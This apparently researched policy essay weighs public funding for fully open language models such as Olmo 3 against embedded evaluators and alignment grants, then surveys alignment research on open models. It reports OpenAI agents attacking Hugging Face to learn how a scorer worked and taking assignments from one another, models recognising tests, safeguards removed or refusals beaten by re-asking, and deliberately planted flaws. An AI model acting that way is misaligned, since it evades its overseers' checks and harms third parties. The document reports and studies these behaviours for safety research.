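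The investigators matched messages to the reasoning of the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. An outsider might have guessed instead that they were after the answers. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. An experiment on Olmo might show that a language model can behave like this, but it could not show what happened at OpenAI in July.

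The investigators didn't find out what had given the model these tendencies. The seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI didn't include how the behaviour arose during training. The day before that agreement, METR had published a proposal for such investigations to examine how the "motives" behind misbehaviour arise from training, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took assignments from one another. The team couldn't check this. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so they couldn't question it, and the company redacted part of their account of how it was trained.

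The team was also short of people. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. More public money could have paid for more people to read the transcripts, but it could not have given the team permission to ask about training.

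### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and the internal tools its own risk teams use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

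*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, describes narrower arrangements that differ between four organisations. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Apollo Research has promised a team of six for four months to look for signs that models subvert the controls on them, and to examine whether training encouraged it (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire, which helped to trace the fault in OLMo 2, will monitor training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

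These pilots seriously challenge the case for fully open models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI as saying that evaluators may see checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment. Such access would provide much of what makes Olmo 3 useful, but for a frontier model. If Apollo can trace a model's attempt to evade its monitors to a particular part of its training, the supporters' first premise will look much weaker, because they hold that researchers need fully open models to answer such questions.

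But only a few dozen people would do that work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Six people also can't pursue the questions of the hundreds of groups that might have downloaded an open model, and none of those groups can repeat the team's experiments to check the results.

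Evaluators also need funding. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000. Anthropic is directly paying its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies already have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A government could give evaluators an income that doesn't come from the firms they examine. That may be a better use of public money than paying for access, which companies can provide for free and which a grant wouldn't oblige them to provide.

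### Grants for alignment research itself

The UK government's AI Security Institute pays for alignment research directly. Its Alignment Project funded 60 of the more than 800 applications it received from 466 institutions in its first round, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients can also get cloud computing.

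The fund stands at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other governments, companies and charities have also contributed, so not all of it is British public money.

Several of the projects would benefit little from an open language model. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using economic theory to work out what rules and incentives might keep AI systems in check. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method that adjusts a model's weights according to a known probability distribution, which would make the outcome easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A funder who equates alignment research with experiments on existing models would overlook such projects.

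Grants let researchers decide whether they need data, processors or a mathematician. But a grant to one group produces nothing others can use unless the group publishes its materials, and a group that needs a fully open model can't build one for £1 million.

### What $30.4 million a year would buy

OMAI's $152 million comes to an average of $30.4 million a year. About half of that is NVIDIA's contribution, which the NSF couldn't redirect to other purposes, so the table also shows what the NSF's own $15 million a year would buy. The grant price is the Alignment Project's fund, which GovCon Exec puts at more than $36.3 million, divided by its first 60 projects.

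| Option | Price | For $30.4 million a year | For $15 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | $2 an hour, as Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3 | 15.2 million hours | 7.5 million hours |
| Awards the size of NDIF's | $9 million, excluding the machines | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Alignment grants | About $605,000 on average | 50 | 25 |
| Model use for investigations like METR's | About $400,000, excluding salaries | 76 | 37 |

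If 1,520 research groups shared 15.2 million hours of computing equally, each would get 10,000 hours, enough to repeat the final preference-training run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think about 15 times. One developer building a family of models like Olmo 3 from scratch would use more than half of the total.

The investigations row is the least realistic, since 76 companies a year won't invite METR in. No price is available for embedded evaluators, but the size of the organisations gives some idea. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. OMAI's average annual funding would have added more than 40% to that, so a government spending this much on evaluation could change the scale of the whole independent field.

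Alignment grants look like the strongest competitor. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. If the other 41 had cost the average amount, funding them would have taken about $25 million, less than OMAI costs in a year. Some were presumably rejected for good reasons, but reviewers had already thought all 41 worth a full application. The average assumes that the full £27 million went to the 60 funded projects. It may be too high, because the institute's February announcement describes that sum as the total funding available, and some of it may have gone elsewhere or not been spent.

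Still, the comparison is unfair to OMAI in one respect. It counts the whole cost of the programme as spending on alignment research, although the models are also meant for chemists and weather forecasters. A funder who cares only about alignment would struggle to find a better use of the money than $30.4 million in grants. But a science agency that wants open models anyway would have to give up their benefits to other fields, such as chemistry, to pay for the grants.

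### Why access may not be enough

A company that grants access can also narrow it. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-level access. By November, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that the access fell short of this because the pilots were brief, evaluators couldn't see the staff's internal messages, and OpenAI limited whom they could talk to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases the company gets to approve who is on the research teams. These terms are better than nothing, and a first pilot may well lead to a broader one, but researchers can't plan a ten-year programme around them.

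Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

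Evaluators who depend on an invitation may also hold back. METR says the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders in affected some of its judgement calls when it drafted and edited its report on the Hugging Face attack, though it stands by its conclusions. Researchers who have downloaded Olmo 3 don't have to worry about losing access to it.

Public money for the alternatives isn't certain to last either. The UK AI Security Institute said in February that applications for a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes another such programme as unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

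The options also work better together, so choosing only one would be a mistake. NDIF lets users load checkpoints, so a group without its own hardware could use it to compare Olmo 3 before and after preference training, and a grant could pay the student who does the work. The options could also help test the suspicion that OpenAI's agents followed one another's instructions because the company had trained them to collaborate. An evaluator inside OpenAI might find evidence for this in the training records but be unable to publish the records. If she could publish just the suspicion, a university group could train two copies of Olmo 3 from the same checkpoint, one with examples of collaboration and one without, and count how often each follows instructions from an unfamiliar agent.

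## The objection that public money should not pay for open release

A government can stop paying for grants, computing time or evaluators if it dislikes the results, but it can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Some people who work on AI risk therefore object to releasing capable models openly, however useful researchers might find them. They argue that users can remove a released model's safeguards and that a published recipe helps everyone build more capable systems. If public money paid for the release, the public would share responsibility for any resulting damage.

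### The objectors' case

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, make this case in detail in *Beyond the Binary*. They argue that developers should open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks: "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all." They note that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while adapting it, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licences give little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for that purpose.

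People often deliberately remove safeguards from open-weight models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of versions of advanced models on Hugging Face with the safeguards removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose release OpenAI had delayed for extra safety tests.

A company that runs its own model can at least watch for misuse. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Ai2 couldn't detect or block such misuse by someone running Olmo 3 on a private machine.

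Fully open models raise a further problem. Özcan and her co-authors argue that publishing data and code as well as weights "expands the attack surface", because it makes a model easier to retrain for another purpose. Supporters of public funding value this ease of retraining, but the files that let an alignment researcher retrain OLMo 2 on altered data would also help someone who wanted to retrain it for harm.

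CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* recommends that governments support European open-weight developers through public procurement, which is worth about €2 trillion a year in the EU, without relying on direct subsidies. It also criticises Europe for spending heavily on computing and training but comparatively little on preparing society for misuse. On this view, a government that pays for OpenEuroLLM should also pay for defences against models it doesn't control.

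### What a public model adds to misuse

The harm someone could do with Olmo 3 matters less to a funder's decision than the harm they could do only because Olmo 3 exists. This difference is the marginal risk. For a single kind of task, a simple version is:

added ability = max(0, new model's score − best downloadable model's score)

Suppose the best downloadable model completes 30% of a set of dangerous tasks. A new public model that completes 10% adds no risk by this measure, because an attacker would use the better one. A model that completes 35% adds five percentage points. This comparison leaves out cost and convenience, so a weaker model could still add some risk if it were much easier to run.

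In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each model with older closed models from Anthropic. The institute tested the models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

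| Open-weight model | Short tasks | 32-step network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The upper figure of seven months comes from GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than a closed model that was behind the frontier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-protected company. But safeguards did little to stop the testers. DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks, and the testers overcame the refusals by asking again.

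AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. The next Chinese release, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, suggests that they hadn't by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, but the agencies had switched off those models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers couldn't have got that score. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights.

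These figures describe the strongest downloadable models, which are the baseline for marginal risk. The comparison didn't include Olmo 3, Apertus or Prelude, so it doesn't show that publicly funded models are 4 to 7 months behind. What is known of those models suggests a much larger gap. Olmo 3.1 Think trails Qwen 3 32B, an older open-weight model of the same size, by almost ten points on hard science questions. An attacker would also have little reason to choose Olmo to save money, because AISI estimates that one long run on the simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5.

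So the weights of today's publicly funded models probably add very little to the risk of misuse. This is an inference from general tests, and a direct comparison on cyber and biological tasks would be better evidence. A small model that runs on a laptop might still help someone who can't run GLM-5.2 and doesn't want to send requests to a company's server, though Chinese and American companies release small models too.

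### How the baseline can move

The marginal-risk argument can let total risk grow when every developer uses it. Özcan and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it. Each such release raises the baseline for the next one. If every new model adds only two points to the best score available, ten releases add 20, even though no single step looks dangerous. A public funder could avoid this by comparing each new model with a fixed level of danger as well as with the current best.

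The baseline also depends on China, where developers release most of the leading open-weight models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also stressed security and control. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government hasn't decided how to balance these goals. A crackdown wouldn't remove models that people already have, but it could stop the baseline from rising.

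Suppose that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 months and publicly funded models trail it by 24. A public model would then appear 18 months after an equally capable open-weight model. If companies stopped releasing weights, public models would match the last company release after about 18 months, and each later public model would offer capabilities not yet openly available. OMAI runs until 2030 and OpenEuroLLM until 2028, so a release policy that suits today's models may not suit the projects' final ones.

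### The data

Most of the text used to train Olmo 3 and Apertus was already on the public web, so publishing it reveals little new information. It does save work, since Ai2's cleaned collection of scientific papers would help anyone training a specialised model, including for harmful purposes.

CFG argues that in fields such as biosecurity, the specialised data needed to adapt a model for dangerous work is often harder to obtain than the model. If so, releasing general web text adds little risk, but releasing a new collection of sensitive laboratory results could add a lot, even if the model trained on it were weak. This matters for OMAI because its purpose is to serve working scientists. The Department of Energy hasn't promised to publish the training data for Genesis-Science-1. Withholding it would be consistent with CFG's argument, but would keep alignment researchers from tracing what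 the model learned back to that data.

### The recipe

Releasing a weak model can still reveal a method that makes strong models cheaper to train. In some cases, Ai2's Olmo Hybrid matched earlier models with about half the training data. Training on half the data takes about half the computing, so a developer could spend less or train a better model for the same price. The gain may shrink for larger models, but if it holds, a company with a hundred times Ai2's computing would save a hundred times as much without having to publish anything in return.

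It is hard to say how much public recipes add to what companies already know. Moonshot published a technical report with Kimi K3, and the leading American companies run far more experiments than Ai2 does. Public recipes therefore probably help developers who are behind more than they help the leading ones. Supporters can't dismiss this effect, because they count it as a benefit when published records save developers computing.

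A funder interested mainly in alignment could reduce this risk by funding models like Pythia, whose fairly conventional design is good for studying how models learn but offers companies little help in training better ones. Research on efficient new architectures, which OMAI supports, does more to help companies train better models than to show how models learn.

### Tiers, filters and grant conditions

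In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model in proportion to the evidence that it is safe. They expect most models to remain open to everyone. If a more capable model crossed a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only researchers whose identity and purpose had been checked could download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could run it in a controlled sandbox without holding its weights. Some models might be too dangerous to share even in these ways. Government safety institutes would lead work on the thresholds and tests.

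A restricted tier could keep much of a fully open model's usefulness to alignment researchers, because they could still see the training data and checkpoints. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, want publicly backed institutions to provide something similar for frontier research, so that companies no longer decide who gets access and what researchers may study. But every approved download creates another copy that could leak, and vetting applicants takes staff. A restricted tier would also exclude some of the students and small groups that an open model is supposed to serve.

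A developer can also filter hazardous material out of the corpus before training, which researchers have tested by training models from scratch. Filtering appeals to funders because it affects what the model learns, whereas a user can undo a refusal added later. It doesn't stop someone who has the missing material from training the model on it. Filtering also conflicts slightly with full openness, since publishing everything removed would give people a collection of the most hazardous documents. The developer could publish the final training mix and withhold the removed documents. Researchers could still trace the model's behaviour, because the mix is what it learned from.

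Grant conditions may be the most practical option, since a funder can set them without waiting for an international agreement. Before each release, an outside institute could test the model with its safeguards removed and compare it with the best model already available for download. If the new model added too much risk, the developer would move it to a restricted tier but keep its funding, because the threat of losing money would give it a reason to play down the danger. The NSF is well placed to set such conditions because, as of June 2026, it had not committed most of its money for OMAI.

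Neither the NSF's announcement of OMAI nor the award abstract sets such a condition. Ai2 has published safety scores for Olmo 3, the Swiss team has published a charter for Apertus, and OpenEuroLLM plans to evaluate safety in every official EU language. These efforts are useful, but they mostly concern how a model behaves as released. To answer the objection, a programme would need to assess the risks of what the model could do after someone altered it, and to have a release policy stating which results would lead the developer to withhold the model.

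The EU's AI Act may require developers of larger models to address this objection. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has to assess and reduce those risks, even if the model is open source. Training Apertus 1.5 took about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations, 71% of the threshold, by the estimates used for the programmes above. The Domyn consortium plans a model with more than 400 billion parameters. If the model uses all of them for every token, its training would cross the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, fewer than Ai2 used for Olmo 3.

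### The advocates' replies

In July 2026 a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by early August. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws a company would miss. They also want governments to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests. NVIDIA and AMD, which both sell processors that open models run on, are among the signatories. NVIDIA also co-funds OMAI, and AMD's Finnish laboratory co-leads OpenEuroLLM.

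A recent incident illustrates the argument about defence. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. The incident supports releasing capable open-weight models, but it is weaker evidence for releasing the less capable ones that governments fund. A restricted tier for vetted defenders might also have worked just as well.

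Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, doubts that closed models offer the control their makers claim. He is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter. He argues that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people who worry Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were never customers. The accounts Anthropic banned suggest that at least some of them were. Krikorian's stronger argument is that capable open models already circulate beyond Washington's reach, and refusing to fund Olmo wouldn't withdraw them.

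Frank argues that the hard part of making a biological weapon is getting practical expertise, materials and access to a laboratory, which no text generator supplies. Amodei expects that to change, and in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic he worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. Even a much better public model would add little risk if Frank is right, but if Amodei is right, the safe level of openness depends on how much practical help a model can give, which only careful tests can establish.

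### Where release should stop

Even so, the two sides partly agree. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models built by startups and universities. The letter's signatories also support rigorous testing, with protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

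Neither Amodei nor the signatories give a score at which release should stop. Both positions seem to allow the release of models like Olmo 3 and Apertus. Both would also presumably rule out a model that, with its safeguards removed, could guide a small group without expert training through making a pandemic virus. For models in between, the dispute is largely about what counts as "demonstrated". If it means that someone has already used a model to cause serious harm, the rule comes too late, because nobody can reverse a release. If a result in a controlled test is enough, Amodei and the signatories could agree to stop release when independent testers show that a model with its safeguards removed gives substantial new help with a catastrophic attack and defenders have no adequate response ready.

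## What alignment research has been done with fully open models

Releasing a model like Olmo 3 probably adds little risk today, but even a small risk needs a benefit to justify it. For alignment research, the benefit depends on what outsiders have learned from the released data, code and checkpoints. In the clearest example, researchers at Goodfire used Ai2's preference data to forecast how training would change a model, and then to find out why the model had become more willing to answer harmful requests.

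### Forecasting what preference data will teach

Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, contains about 260,000 pairs of answers. Nobody can read them all, so developers usually find out what a model learns from such data by training it and running tests. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to work this out before training.

The researchers took a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, showed it both answers in every pair and recorded its activations. Single activations are hard to interpret, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Many features correspond to something people can name, such as a kind of formatting or the wording of a refusal. The researchers sorted the autoencoder's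 roughly 65,000 features into 814 groups of features that tended to activate together.

They then divided the pairs into 512 topics, according to the features that appeared in either answer. At this stage they ignored which answer Ai2 had marked as better. If they had sorted by that, each topic would have shown a preference simply because of how they had built it. For each pair and each group of features, they calculated:

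u = (features found only in the better answer − features found only in the worse answer) / features in the group

Suppose a group of ten features represents refusing. If one of them appears only in the better answer and seven appear only in the worse one, u is −0.6, and the pair teaches the model to refuse less. The forecast for a topic compares its pairs with all the others:

Δ = (average u inside the topic) − (average u outside it)

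The subtraction is necessary because better answers in Dolci tend to be longer, and longer answers are more likely to contain almost any feature. The team also split the data in half and dropped any forecast whose direction differed between the halves.

When they trained the model and measured what had changed, the forecasts explained 90% of the variation between groups of features (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which started from the type of request instead of the content of the answers, explained 58%. Many of its request types each made up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model much.

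The 90% figure is impressive, but it comes from a narrow test. The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, not Olmo, though the team had put it through Ai2's post-training. They also measured the changes on requests taken from Dolci, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts a model's behaviour on requests unlike its training data.

As a check, the team deliberately planted habits in the training data. In one case, they altered about 5% of the data so that the answers kept mentioning goblins, and the trained model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to a set of standard tests. Their methods for blocking unwanted learning greatly reduced these mentions.

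### Where the harmful answers came from

One forecast was that Dolci would make the model refuse fewer unsafe requests, and standard safety tests confirmed it. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives an example of the preference pairs responsible. The prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and tells the model to play a rogue AI that has to find someone selling an illicit substance. The answer marked as better complies, and the one marked as worse refuses. When a user claiming to be a thriller writer asked for details of an illegal gun modification, the model refused before preference training but tried to help afterwards.

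Delta learning may explain how these examples got in, because it marks the large model's answer as better regardless of what the answer contains. If the large model plays along with a story and the small one refuses, training on that pair rewards playing along. Ettinger and colleagues also found that preference training improved the model only when the two answers contrasted strongly, as a full answer and a refusal do. This explanation fits the example, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

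Preference training also made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests, including ones that only sounded dangerous. A good repair therefore had to restore refusals of harmful requests without bringing back the needless ones.

In their earlier study of OLMo 2, researchers at Goodfire had removed the 30,000 most suspicious pairs, or swapped their labels, and trained again. Bhalla and colleagues compared filtering with three other methods. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model ties the behaviour to the instruction, which the developer later takes away. Activation steering pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction while it trains. Reward shaping changes the reward itself:

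r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With this penalty, an answer can no longer earn a reward just for complying.

The team tested the repairs on Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing needless refusals. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the team left it out of the safety results. Filtering can only stop a model from learning something, whereas a larger λ can make it refuse harmful requests more often than it did before preference training.

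Goodfire describes the result as a similar gain in performance "without the safety degradation". The paper makes the more cautious claim that reward shaping kept much of the gain in general ability. Goodfire is building the technique into a product called Silico, so it has a reason to present the results favourably.

The method worked less well on narrower problems. Preference training had also taught the Llama model to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions, to invent web links on sensitive subjects, to recognise which test a question came from, and to write fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills fish. Recognising tests matters for safety because a model that does so could behave better during a test than elsewhere. The best repair for each problem reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable.

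The fan fiction case shows why it helps to have the data from every training stage. The team removed the relevant preference pairs, but the model still became somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found a much larger batch of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. Ai2 (2026) describes the fan fiction as a change in Olmo, but the team ran this experiment on a Llama model trained on Dolci.

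The forecasting half of the study relied more on Ai2's data than on its model. For the repairs on Olmo, the team also used the checkpoints from just before preference training. None of this work required the pretraining text, and neither did the work on OLMo 2's refusals.

### Planting a flaw during training

Researchers can train a model to have a particular flaw, such as a bad habit or hidden belief, then test whether their tools can find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments.

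Researchers who deliberately train a flaw into a model to study it have to add the flaw at the end if they start from a company's finished model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares this with introducing the flaw during the original post-training, along with everything else the model learns at that stage. The researchers could do this with OLMo because it is fully open. With Google's Gemma, they had to start from the finished assistant and add another round of preference training, using OLMo's preference data.

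How researchers plant a flaw in a model affects how easily tools that read the model's internals can detect it. In one case, researchers planted the same behaviour in three ways, then repeated this with training examples from a different source. The flaw became harder to find in all three, by widely varying amounts, and the order from easiest to hardest changed. A tool that finds flaws added at the end of training may therefore miss flaws acquired during ordinary training, which are the ones that matter in practice. Testing for this requires the original post-training data and a checkpoint from before post-training, and few companies release both.

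### Leaving dangerous biology out

Post-training often teaches a model not to use certain knowledge without removing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would be safer if it had never been trained on text about dangerous biology. They had to train their own models because the training data of any existing model, fully open or not, would already have included such text.

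They gave their models the same architecture as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia and used the public web collection DCLM for pretraining. To find hazardous text, they first searched every document for a list of telltale terms. In the gentler version of the filter, they then used a small classifier to select which of the flagged annealing text to remove. In the stricter version, they removed everything the search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. They repeated some of the remaining text when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

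The team then attacked the models by training them further on text related to biological threats. Such an attack usually takes only a few hundred steps to defeat the safeguards that developers add in post-training. The filtered models still resisted the attack after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the team saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing used for training.

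This is an advance, though an attack is still cheap. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 12 GPU hours, or $25 at $2 an hour, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Finding that much suitable text is harder, and many people who can rent a GPU for a day couldn't do it.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. The researchers found that circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the activations harmful subjects produce, helped with this. But nothing they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

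The test used multiple-choice questions about biology that experts considered related to dangerous work but harmless in themselves. A low score therefore suggests, but doesn't directly show, that a model would be less useful to someone making a weapon. The models were also weak because the team chose to stop training when the unfiltered one could answer half of these questions, and to use the rest of its computing for more filtering experiments.

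### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) soon reused the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. The web is full of stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and some researchers worry that models learn from them how an AI is supposed to act. The study tested this by changing the text about AI in models' training data.

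They used the earlier model as their baseline and trained three more of the same size. For the first, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent machines and creatures. For the second, they kept the original text but added documents about AIs behaving badly, which made up about 1% of the total. The third got the same quantity of documents about AIs behaving well.

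The team compared the models on 4,174 questions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had written from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own. Several language models, including two versions of Olmo 3, wrote the extra documents around 2,671 of the questions. The team held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would spread to them.

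The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions the documents hadn't covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The bad examples raised the rate by six points on questions the documents covered and not at all on the others. Random guessing would score 50%, so both 45% and 51% could reflect confusion as much as misalignment. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate, but the filter flagged more than 9% of the pretraining data, and the text it flagged included neutral material as well as stories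 about evil machines.

The team next put all four models through Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning and a version of its preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model previously trained on examples of good behaviour. The model previously trained on examples of bad behaviour now did better than the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that stories about bad AI simply produce bad AI. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

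Some of the 25-point gap may come from Ai2's post-training data. Its safety examples mostly concern toxic content and people who want help doing harm, whereas the test questions concern deception and the pursuit of power. A developer whose post-training covered those subjects might gain less from changing the pretraining text. The test measures which action a model picks from a list, which may differ from what an AI agent would do during a long task.

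The method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points. Adding the new documents only in the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit, so a researcher could try many variations from a late checkpoint, such as one of Prelude's.

### When one family of models misleads

A striking result from an experiment on one model may be true only of that model. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a mathematics version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, first with correct rewards and then with progressively worse ones. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of reward added to the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

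| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one problem to train on | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. The figures changed between versions of the work. Lambert, one of the researchers, gives 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

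Meta's Llama and Ai2's OLMo 2 did not respond to the rewards in the same way as Qwen. Someone who had tested only Qwen might have concluded that the content of a reward barely matters. That would be alarming for alignment researchers, since developers rely on rewards to shape how a model behaves.

The explanation in the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* is that the training method strengthens whatever habits a model already has. Qwen's mathematics models often write solutions as Python code, without running it, and tend to perform better when they do. Random rewards made this habit more common. A model without a similarly useful habit would not benefit as much.

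Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction because of how the training method, GRPO, limits its updates. GRPO has the model write several answers to a problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Within one step, it stops pushing a token's probability further once it passes a set limit. If the limits are 20% either way, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but the limits can only cut off the downward pushes, so on balance a token that was already likely becomes more likely.

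Other researchers have suggested different explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to test questions in the training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines the effect of the limits using training data that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores, arguing that training should be credited with better reasoning only if the model beats what it could already do with a few worked examples in the prompt.

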